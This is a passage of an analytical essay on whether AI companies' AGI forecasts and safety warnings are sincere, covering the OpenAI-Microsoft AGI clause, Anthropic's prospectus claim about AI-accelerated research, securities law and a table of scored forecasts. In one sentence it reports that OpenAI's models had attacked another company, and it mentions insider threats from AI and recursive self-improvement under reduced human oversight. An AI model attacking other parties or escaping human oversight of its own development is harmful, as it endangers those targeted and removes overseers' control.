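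AI Now also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only the methods of the time, and developers have since had more than a year and a half to find others, so the survey is a poor guide to what the same researchers would say today.

AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other use of money. Its example is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed worries about emissions from data centres. He thought people wouldn't coordinate well enough to solve climate change anyway, so the better bet was to build the data centres and let AI solve it.

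Anyone who accepts Schmidt's argument that AGI is near and could fix the climate will find it hard to object to any particular data centre. That doesn't make the argument wrong, because AGI would deserve very high priority if both claims were true. Critics therefore need to show that AGI is further off, or less useful, than Schmidt thinks.

AI Now makes a stronger argument when it says that developers rarely explain how AGI would deliver the promised benefits. People who sold earlier technical fixes for social problems at least had to show how those fixes would work. With AGI, developers often say that a sufficiently intelligent system will work it out, as Altman told investors in 2019 about OpenAI's own revenue.

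Finally, AI Now argues that the expectation of AGI keeps money flowing into chips and data centres, which strengthens the few companies that already control them. It compares this to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration, worried about Japan, spent a billion dollars on general advances in AI and got little for it. But Anthropic reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so its investors are paying for an existing business as well as the prospect of AGI. This part of the argument also shows who benefits from the belief that AGI is near, but it doesn't show why anyone holds that belief.

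In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain how belief in AGI survives disappointment. Ordinary hype is short-lived because customers can try the promised product, and their enthusiasm fades if it doesn't work. He uses "deep hype" for promises that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, which are nearly impossible to check now.

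If one expectation about AGI fails, its promoters can move to another, because it is uncertain what AGI means, what it will be used for, when it will come and what it will be worth. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts this with insulin, which has such a narrow purpose that a failure is hard to recover from. People fill the gaps in knowledge about AGI with scenarios and metaphors, which are easier to produce than facts. Listeners don't recognise these as fiction because engineers and scientists supply them.

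The money comes from venture capital, which backs unprofitable companies in the hope of very large gains later. An early investor can do well even if AGI never arrives, as long as someone else pays more for the shares. Belsunces Gonçalves describes a recursive process in which uncertainty leaves room for stories about AGI, the stories attract money and attention, and the money and attention keep the stories going.

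Forecasters are protected from being proved wrong if they keep moving the date, give no date, or give a date without a specific outcome. Altman told Amazon's customers that by the end of 2027 what people expect AI to do "will just have totally changed", and there is no obvious way for that to turn out false. Aschenbrenner's forecast is much easier to check because he gave both a year and a description of the knowledge work that AI would be able to do. The theory fits Altman's statement well and Aschenbrenner's badly, although Aschenbrenner was also raising money.

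The paper is theoretical and relies on a selection of statements by AGI's promoters, so it can't rule out that they are vague about timing because they honestly don't know when AGI will arrive. Testing this would require comparing developers with equally uncertain forecasters who have nothing to sell. OpenAI's difficulties in December 2026 also suggest that investors do eventually hold developers to some measure, even if that measure is the quarterly loss.

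### Are warnings of danger marketing?

A person can say that AGI is near or that it is dangerous without saying both. When a New Yorker writer told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in 2023 that he feared for humanity, Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. In 1951, when computers could barely play draughts, Alan Turing told an audience that machines might eventually take control.

AI Now thinks warnings about AI have the same effect as boasts, because they portray AI as all-powerful, encourage governments to race China for it, and draw attention to the systems they are supposed to restrain. It even says that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

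The people with the most AI to sell have mostly played down its dangers, which they would have little reason to do if warnings helped sales. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. These statements are good evidence that the technology industry as a whole isn't using warnings to sell AI, but they don't settle whether OpenAI or Anthropic is. A young company looking for attention might gain from a warning that would only alarm Microsoft's shareholders.

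The young companies haven't warned consistently either. By November 2023 Altman was telling an interviewer that he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that the world was heading for its best period ever. He raised extinction again in 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. If warnings attracted investors, one would expect Anthropic's prospectus to include them in full, but Mowshowitz thinks it downplays the danger.

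The fear of AGI is older than the companies developing it. Turing warned of the danger, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out at length in his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before Altman and Musk founded OpenAI. Neither Turing nor Bostrom had an AI company to promote, so their warnings are good evidence against the idea that the danger is a sales pitch. They aren't evidence that AGI is near, since neither man claimed that such machines were a few years away. A developer could be sincere and correct about the danger while exaggerating how soon AGI will arrive.

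A related charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests. Andrew Ng argues that frightened governments will write rules that block free rival models. *AGI Hype*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a different case by comparing four scenarios, based on whether AGI arrives and whether rules target present-day AI or AGI. If AGI arrives, the essay treats the effect on today's companies as unclear under either kind of rule. If it doesn't, rules aimed at present-day AI would cost the companies money, while rules aimed at AGI would leave them free to profit from ordinary products. The essay concludes that companies should always prefer lawmakers to worry about AGI.

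That conclusion assumes that rules aimed at AGI would not hurt the companies if AGI never comes. But a limit on the size of training runs would restrict a frontier developer as soon as it took effect, even if AGI were a century away. One reader replied that people who believe AGI is imminent won't change their minds when they learn that the claim is good for business. The essay's author agreed that policy should follow evidence from across the field, and objected only to basing it on what the industry says.

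How companies respond to specific proposed rules is better evidence of what they want. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety requirements on the largest models. In June 2026 Altman went to Washington to argue against requiring developers to get government approval before releasing new models, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI's IPO Ambitions Jolt as Anthropic Throws Curveball* (2026), which cites Reuters. A large company hoping to shut out small ones might be expected to welcome compulsory approval.

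A milder form of regulatory capture is still possible. OpenAI asked Congress to expand testing at the Commerce Department instead, and by September Altman was backing a federal framework, independent auditors and industry-wide standards, which established companies would probably help write. The charge of capture would be much stronger if critics could point to a rule that developers supported and that burdened their smaller rivals more.

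### What the 2026 warnings cost

Anthropic disclosed on 1 June 2026 that it was preparing to sell shares, and OpenAI did the same on 8 June (Fortune, 2026). In the same fortnight, both companies published warnings that frontier AI was advancing too fast, released their most powerful models so far, and offered developers free tools, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026).

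We can't tell from the timing whether the AGI talk in June was promotion. It was an excellent time to promote the companies, since investors were deciding what they were worth. But rapid progress could also have produced everything that happened that fortnight, because better models give a company more to sell, raise the price it can ask for its shares, and give it reason to worry.

The wording of the warnings is more informative. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* quotes Anthropic as wanting an option to "slow or temporarily pause" AI research, and Altman as proposing an international body that could slow development "when needed". Neither proposal required Anthropic or OpenAI to slow anything that month. Dario Amodei had already said that a slower pace would be safer but that his company couldn't slow down alone. That may well be true, but it also means that the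 call required nothing of Anthropic unless its competitors agreed. In the cheap-talk model, investors could therefore learn little from it.

Altman's announcement that OpenAI would not list in 2026 looks more like a sacrifice. He told Fortune on 11 September that safety concerns made this an "ill-advised moment" for a listing, and that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that weren't obviously in its shareholders' interests. For a company losing billions of dollars a quarter, giving up a share sale to protect that freedom would be costly.

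How much Altman gave up depends on what OpenAI had been planning. In OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), the company warned that a listing might take some time because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Two days later, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026), Altman gave employees a timeframe for the listing that ran well into 2027. Later in June, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. A leading reason was that SpaceX's shares had jumped after its listing and then fallen quickly.

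On 20 August, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, had told staff the company would go public in 2027 and could do so earlier if growth held up. Friar also said that the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility. OpenAI's operating loss had just grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter, which disappointed shareholders.

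So by September Altman was giving up the chance to list in late 2026, which OpenAI already thought it would probably not use. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook had also noted in June that by waiting, OpenAI could see how investors reacted to Anthropic's finances and adjust its own price. Altman said he felt no pressure to list. In November he told a conference that he wasn't worried about going second, because investors' demand for AI companies exceeded the supply, according to Askanews' *OpenAI, Altman*. If he meant that, he didn't think he was giving up much.

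Delaying its listing may have cost OpenAI a lot of money. Anthropic sold about $79 billion of new shares in its November listing, while OpenAI was extending the deadline for investors to join a much smaller round. But an OpenAI listing might also have gone badly in the same nervous market, and what the delay reveals about Altman's sincerity depends on how much he expected in September that it would cost. Safety could easily have been one of his reasons. That would fit with OpenAI's notice three months earlier, in June, which said that some things would be easier in private but didn't specify which.

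Anthropic deserves the same scrutiny. Amodei wrote on 12 September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". On 18 November, the company priced 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and it will have to justify that price to shareholders who expect growth. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic won't slow down unilaterally. Anthropic did commit, without waiting for its competitors, to giving independent evaluators permanent access inside the company, even though they may find things it would rather keep private.

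OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August. Those engineers could have been improving products when the company badly needed revenue. OpenAI had other reasons for the move, since its models had just attacked another company and it could expect legal trouble. The move is good evidence that OpenAI was worried about its existing models, but that doesn't mean it believed AGI was near.

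## AGI claims with legal consequences: the OpenAI-Microsoft contract and Anthropic's prospectus

Most claims about AGI have no legal consequences, but two documents are exceptions. Under a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, some of Microsoft's most valuable rights would have ended when AGI arrived. In autumn 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in a prospectus how much AI was speeding up its own research, and they can sue if the prospectus misled them.

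### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would cover its computing costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement through its later versions. OpenAI used its charter's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work. It later said on its website that its board would decide when the company had built AGI, and that Microsoft's licence wouldn't cover AGI.

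OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, because it could then keep its best systems to itself or license them to others, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late declaration. OpenAI had also capped what its early investors could earn, and in 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined the board paying them their capped return and saying "bye". In practice, the board would have started a dispute with the company that supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing capacity, and the definition was vague enough that the legal arguments could have lasted years.

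In 2019, Altman told investors that AGI would work out how to earn them a return, but the clause excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence. Satya Nadella may well have believed it when he said in 2023 that he wasn't worried about AGI "showing up fast", but the clause also gave him a reason to say so. Microsoft was putting OpenAI's models into its products, and its shareholders would have wanted to hear that the licence would last.

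OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more concrete definition of AGI for their contract than the one in OpenAI's charter. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on documents that OpenAI had given investors about an unpublished 2023 agreement between the two companies. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

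Profit is a poor measure of AGI as the charter defines it. A system that outdoes people at most jobs would qualify, but OpenAI might never make $100 billion from it if three rivals sold equally good systems at barely above cost. A chatbot with a billion subscribers might make that much and still be worse than people at most jobs. The reported wording also concerned the profit that systems could generate, so OpenAI didn't need to have earned the money already. The companies could still have argued about how many years to count, since a product that can make $5 billion a year can make $100 billion in twenty years.

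The profit test favoured Microsoft, which would keep its rights until OpenAI could plausibly pay its early investors in full. OpenAI could therefore no longer gain by declaring AGI as soon as a model seemed capable enough.

In January 2025, a few weeks after The Information's report, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". The following month, Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to award themselves AGI milestones, and that he would rather look for 10 per cent economic growth. Each man's view suited his company's position under the contract. This is weak evidence of bias, because the heads of a research company and a software company might well disagree about AGI anyway.

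The companies rewrote the arrangement in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Until then, Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and developers could still build on OpenAI's models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

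OpenAI again had more to gain from an early date, since verification would free it to sell through other cloud companies. The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, but nothing in the published wording guarded against a late one, because the panel only checked declarations that OpenAI had already made. If OpenAI had built AGI and not declared it, to stay on good terms with Microsoft, the panel would have had nothing to verify. In a broadcast on the day of the announcement, Altman set two public goals: an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI could claim to have reached the first goal without calling it AGI, and therefore without invoking the contract.

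On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that their contract's definition of AGI had not changed, nor had the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. They didn't reveal the definition, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the $100 billion test still applied. By then Amazon, Microsoft's biggest rival in cloud computing, was also an investor in OpenAI and a partner. While Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted, they limited what Amazon could do with OpenAI's models. Amazon's involvement therefore gave OpenAI more to gain, and Microsoft more to lose, from an early declaration of AGI.

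Two months later, on 27 April, the companies removed the trigger. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took this to mean that the AGI clause had ended. OpenAI can now sell elsewhere without first convincing a panel that it has reached AGI, and Microsoft's payments can't be cut short by an AGI declaration. On the published terms, neither company now gains or loses under the contract if AGI comes early.

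By September, less than five months later, OpenAI's leaders were speaking openly of AGI's arrival. OpenAI's models had improved a lot by then, but its leaders may also have waited until saying so had no contractual consequences. While the clause was in force, announcing AGI could have started a legal fight whether or not the announcement was true. In nearly seven years under the clause, OpenAI never completed a declaration that would have ended Microsoft's rights, which is at least a reason to ask what test for AGI its leaders were using in September.

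### Anthropic's three filings

Anthropic's claim concerned a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems speeds up the development of the next. This was narrower than a claim to have built AGI. The company published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November, before its shares began trading on 19 November. Some of the changes were routine. As National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains, the October version had blank spaces for third-quarter results and contractual obligations, and Anthropic filled most of them a week later.

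Anthropic also kept changing one paragraph about the speed of its research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, compares the three versions. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterward. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. On 10 November, it announced that it had decided the threshold was met.

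The threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's published plan for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Zinner, the policy gives two ways to meet it. One is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that its models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the baseline rate. For the doubling to count, automated research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, as opposed to more staff or compute. Anthropic must also think continuing the trend is likely to bring even greater acceleration.

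If Anthropic's models would have gained 10 points a year on some test of ability without AI's help, the doubling requires about 20. Doubling the researchers' output isn't enough, because extra output doesn't improve models at a fixed rate. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. The article also said of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet."

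Anthropic qualified its 2 November statement in several ways, which IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) translated at length for Chinese readers. Anthropic based its expectation on internal measurements and on the next generation of models. It had not judged that any existing model met the threshold, and it was still assessing the data. It also said it didn't plan to let Claude design and develop frontier models on its own without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

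Eight days later, Anthropic had dropped the sentence about existing models. It wrote that "we have met this threshold", but based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In its 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a document describing how it tested the model, Anthropic stated that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two documents are compatible, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading. But someone who read only that Anthropic had met its threshold could easily think that a model meeting it already exists.

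Anthropic had been approaching this position for some months. In an August risk report, it put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The November determination was compatible with that estimate, since "at least 1.5" includes 2, but it depended more on forecasts. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

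### Warning or sales pitch

The statement can be read as a warning because Anthropic put it among the risk factors, the part of a prospectus that lists reasons not to buy the shares. Anthropic also made an embarrassing admission alongside it, that the company had missed earlier accelerations in its own laboratory. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the company would probably have publicized a selling point.

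An outside check also supports the warning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that by October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. On that estimate, the pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times the earlier rate without it.

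METR also reviewed the August risk report and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. It calculated that figures in the unredacted report implied a factor of 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Such an understatement would be hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic was exaggerating to sell shares.

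METR depended on Anthropic for its data, though, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most convincing, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That reason makes sense commercially, and it would also make sense for a company worried about safety. Investors therefore have METR's judgement but can't check most of the reasoning behind it.

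The first argument for calling Anthropic's statement a sales pitch is that it appears in a prospectus. IT之家 notes that sceptics will say a prospectus both discloses and promotes, and that a company about to sell shares has every reason to suggest that its product will soon improve itself. Mowshowitz, who isn't a sceptic about AI progress, reads the October filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan, and as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. An investor who accepts that plan will take "we may imminently meet" the threshold as good news, wherever in the document it appears.

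Anthropic has also described a delay in training its next large model differently to different audiences, as Tech Trenches' hostile commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. The October prospectus included the delay of "more than a month" among its risks and warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to its competitors. On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei cited a delay of at least six weeks in arguing for slowing the industry down. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, but an index provider was adding them to its global indexes the same day, which forced some funds to buy.

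The commentary treats this as one fact presented in two ways. Both presentations could be accurate, since a delay can protect the public and also cost shareholders money. But the example shows that a company can list something as a risk and later use it as a credential.

Investors' reactions don't settle the question. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October. Their estimates fell to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and fell again after technology shares dropped sharply on 5 November. Estimates fell in the days after Anthropic first wrote that it might soon meet the threshold, but the whole sector was falling at the time.

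The 10 November amendment contained the determination and the first price range, $70 to $78 a share, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic sold at $83. The shares opened at $111.50 and ended their first day at $97.17, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports. The paragraph about acceleration clearly didn't deter buyers, but nobody can say how much it added to the price, if anything, because they were also considering very fast revenue growth.

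Meeting the threshold does create some work for Anthropic. Its policy sets out plans to record critical AI-development activity, use AI to look for security threats from insiders (human or artificial), and test its safeguards more thoroughly, all of which cost money. The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The determination therefore places a greater burden on Anthropic than an essay calling for caution would, but a much smaller one than a promise to stop.

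Anthropic could have meant the paragraph as both a warning and a pitch. For judging whether the acceleration was real, METR's review is better evidence than Anthropic's motives.

### What shareholders can sue over

Securities law gave Anthropic another reason to choose its words carefully. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstated an important fact. They can also sue if it omitted an important fact that the company had to include or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company lied or was careless. Directors, the executives who signed the filing and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they can show that they investigated properly.

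An essay or interview carries less legal risk than a prospectus. Investors who sue over one usually have to rely on the general rule against securities fraud and prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. That is very hard to prove about a forecast. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. The acceleration paragraph in the prospectus gives no such date or probability.

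Section 11 damages are broadly the difference between what investors paid, up to the offer price, and what the shares were worth when they sued. Suppose that Anthropic's shares had fallen from $83 to $60 by then, and that everyone who bought in the offering still held theirs. Damages would be $23 on each of about 980 million shares, or roughly $22.5 billion. Anthropic could reduce this by proving that something other than the misleading statement had caused some of the fall, and in this market it could point to many other possible causes.

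Under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, a sincere opinion in a registration statement, such as a forecast, is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. The company can still be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, if the opinion contains a false factual claim, or if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion that would change how a reasonable investor understood it.

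Anthropic's paragraph mixes fact and opinion. The statement that its use of AI "has already been accelerating our research and development" is a claim of fact, while its expectations for future models are opinion. Investors could challenge the factual claim if no acceleration had occurred. If future models disappoint, investors would have to show that Anthropic never expected much from them, or that it concealed how weak the basis for its expectation was. Anthropic stated that it relied on future models and was still assessing the data, which makes concealment harder to prove.

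In the United States, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" that protects listed companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, including forecasts. It generally applies if the company attaches meaningful warnings to a forecast, or if the investors suing can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering. The usual justification is that a company going public has no public record for investors to compare its forecasts with, and has an unusually strong reason to be optimistic.

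Anthropic therefore had no statutory safe harbour for the forecasts in its prospectus. It could still rely on an older, judge-made principle that specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading. Now that it is listed, its later forecasts can qualify for the safe harbour. OpenAI can't use the safe harbour yet because it covers only companies that already file regular public reports. The ban on fraud still applies to what Altman tells investors when OpenAI sells shares privately.

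### Why prospectuses list so many risks

The regulator requires companies to describe the important factors that make their shares risky. A company can be sued if it omits a risk that later comes true, while there is very little downside to including one that never does. A specific warning also helps the company defend its forecasts. Lawyers therefore include almost every risk they can think of, which partly explains Anthropic's 93 pages.

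This weakens the argument that a company must fear whatever it lists. A cautious AI developer would mention catastrophe in its prospectus whether its directors thought the chance was 20 per cent or one in a million, so the mention should hardly change anyone's estimate. The acceleration paragraph deserves more weight, because a company whose research hadn't sped up would be much less likely to claim that it had.

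Investors can also sue a company for describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. The federal appeals court that covers California allowed such claims to proceed against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023. Both companies had warned that data problems might occur, and investors alleged that the problems already had.

Those cases suggest that Anthropic may have made its edits to reduce legal risk, rather than to warn the public or market itself. In October, Anthropic wrote that it might fail to notice an acceleration in time, wording it revised on 2 November. The original wording was legally risky if Anthropic had already failed to notice one. "May imminently meet" would have been similarly risky once people inside Anthropic had concluded that the threshold was met. Liability under Section 11 depends on the registration statement as it stood when it took effect, so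 Anthropic had a strong reason to get the final version right.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may also have prompted the changes. According to the National Law Review article, SEC officials often ask companies to substantiate claims or expand their discussion of risks, though not every edit results from such a request. The SEC normally publishes its letters to companies some weeks after an offering, and they could show whether it asked about acceleration.

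The risk of extinction is harder to word. In September, after Evan Hubinger published his estimate of the danger, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) tried to draft the risk factor. An article on the website The State of AI argued that securities law wasn't designed for such a risk, because its rules about materiality and forward-looking statements assume that the worst outcome is financial. It added that if Anthropic played down the danger, a senior employee's public statements would contradict its filing.

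The conflict with Hubinger is probably less of a legal problem than it looks. In *Omnicare*, the court said that reasonable investors don't expect every fact known to a company to support its opinion, and gave the example of a junior lawyer whose doubts six senior colleagues didn't share. Hubinger is far from junior, but he was estimating something on which experts disagree enormously, and he did it in public, where investors could read it. The point about financial loss is stronger. Shareholders can't collect damages after human extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to make a company describe that risk candidly. The threat is more effective for smaller disasters, because courts and shareholders would still exist afterward.

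### What "AI washing" cases have reached

Regulators use the term "AI washing" for false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. In March 2024, the SEC settled its first such cases, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000. According to the SEC, Delphia had falsely told clients that it used machine learning on their data to choose investments.

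In January 2025, the commission settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice ordering system for drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, although most orders still needed human help. That April, the commission and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas were completing them by hand. Nate was a private company, so founders of unlisted companies can also face fraud charges over their AI claims.

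All these cases concern what a product did at the time. Investigators could count how many of Presto's orders a person had handled. They could check some claims by frontier developers in the same way. In June, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, a figure that Fortune (2026) repeated in its coverage of Anthropic's plans to go public. Anthropic's records would show whether this is true, and giving investors a false figure of that kind could support an ordinary AI-washing case.

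A prediction that AGI will arrive by 2028 is much further from what these cases have covered. Regulators would need evidence that the speaker didn't believe it, such as an internal forecast with a much later date. If Altman tells investors that AGI is already here, he is making a claim about the present, but regulators would first have to establish what he meant by AGI. The contractual definition is gone, so they couldn't hold him to the profit test or send the question to a panel.

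Courts also tend to dismiss investors' claims over vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, on the ground that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Altman's prediction that expectations of AI "will just have totally changed" by the end of 2027 would probably count as puffery. An executive who gave investors a date, a definition and a probability would tell them far more, but would also give them more basis for a lawsuit.

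## How developers' forecasts compare with outsiders' and with events

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, is one of the few developers who gave a probability along with a date. On his blog in December 2011, he forecast human-level AGI using "a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025", assuming no disruption like a nuclear war. A log-normal curve has a long tail to the right, so his average year is later than his most likely year. If the curve starts at the end of 2011, close to half of the probability falls before the end of 2026, so the absence of AGI by then would hardly count against his forecast. The forecast would look very good if AGI arrived in 2028.

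Few other leaders have been that precise. The table lists some of their best-known forecasts and scores them as of early December 2026.

| Who and when | Words used | What would count | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, on his blog, December 2011 | "a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025" | Human-level AGI | Average year 2028 | Not due |
| Elon Musk, to the New York Times, July 2020 | "less than five years from now" | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | July 2025 | Missed |
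| Musk, in an interview on X, April 2024 | "probably around the end of next year" | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, on his blog, September 2024 | "in a few thousand days" | Superintelligence, which he called only "possible" by then | About 2032, if "a few" means three | Not due |
| Dario Amodei, in an essay, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" | No latest date | Impossible to miss |
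| Altman, to Bloomberg, January 2025 | "will probably get developed during this president's term" | AGI, roughly AI that can do what very skilled people in important jobs do | January 2029 | Not due |
| Mark Zuckerberg, on Joe Rogan's podcast, January 2025 | "Probably in 2025" | AI that works as "a sort of mid-level engineer" | End of 2025 | Disputable |
| Amodei, at the Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025 | "in three to six months" | AI writing 90 per cent of "the code" | September 2025 | Depends on whose code |
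| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to reporters, March 2025 | "over the next five to 10 years" | AI starting to show all the complicated capabilities that humans have | 2030 to 2035 | Not due |
| Altman, announcing OpenAI's goals, October 2025 | "by September of 2026" | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Musk, August 2026 | "anything digital" | Superhuman AI at all such tasks by the end of 2027 | End of 2027 | Not due |

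The dates for only five of the eleven forecasts have passed. Musk made the two that clearly missed, which are also the only two of the five about anything like AGI. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met its forecast of building a research intern.

Zuckerberg's forecast was probably a few months too early, though that depends on what a mid-level engineer does. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025. By the company's figures, which relied on another copy of Claude to grade the work, Claude succeeded at about 26 per cent of the most open-ended programming tasks around that time and 76 per cent six months later. An engineer who finished a quarter of such tasks without help would struggle to keep a mid-level job, although much of the job is more routine than those tasks.

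Amodei's forecast that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" is safer to make, because it wouldn't be proved wrong even if powerful AI didn't arrive until 2040.

### Ninety per cent of whose code?

Amodei's forecast about code is more useful because he gave a number and a deadline. On 10 March 2025 he said he expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of the code within three to six months, and that within twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". He expected programmers to still specify what they wanted and make the design decisions, so he wasn't forecasting that 90 per cent of them would lose their jobs.

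He didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2026) collected several figures that January, and Anthropic published another in June.

| Whose code | Share written by AI | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Boris Cherny, head of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code | 100% | January 2026 |
| Claude Code itself | About 90% | January 2026 |
| All of Anthropic | 70–90% | January 2026 |
| All of Anthropic, counting code merged into its codebase | More than 80% | May 2026 |
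| Microsoft | About 30% | April 2025 |
| Python functions on GitHub by US programmers | About 29% | Study published January 2026 |

None of these figures dates from September 2025. The GitHub study covers a website where programmers share code, and its data stop at the end of 2024, so it shows AI's share shortly before Amodei spoke. That share would have had to triple in nine months for him to be right about code in general, and nothing suggests that it did. Heavy users alone can't have raised the total much. If they write 5 per cent of the world's code, and AI writes 90 per cent of theirs and 30 per cent of everyone else's, the overall share is only 33 per cent.

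The forecast was much more accurate for Anthropic itself. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before Claude Code launched in February 2025, and more than 80 per cent fifteen months later. Amodei said in October 2025 that the forecast had already come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Three months later, a spokesperson gave Fortune a range of 70 to 90 per cent, which suggests that Amodei was thinking of the most enthusiastic teams or rounding up.

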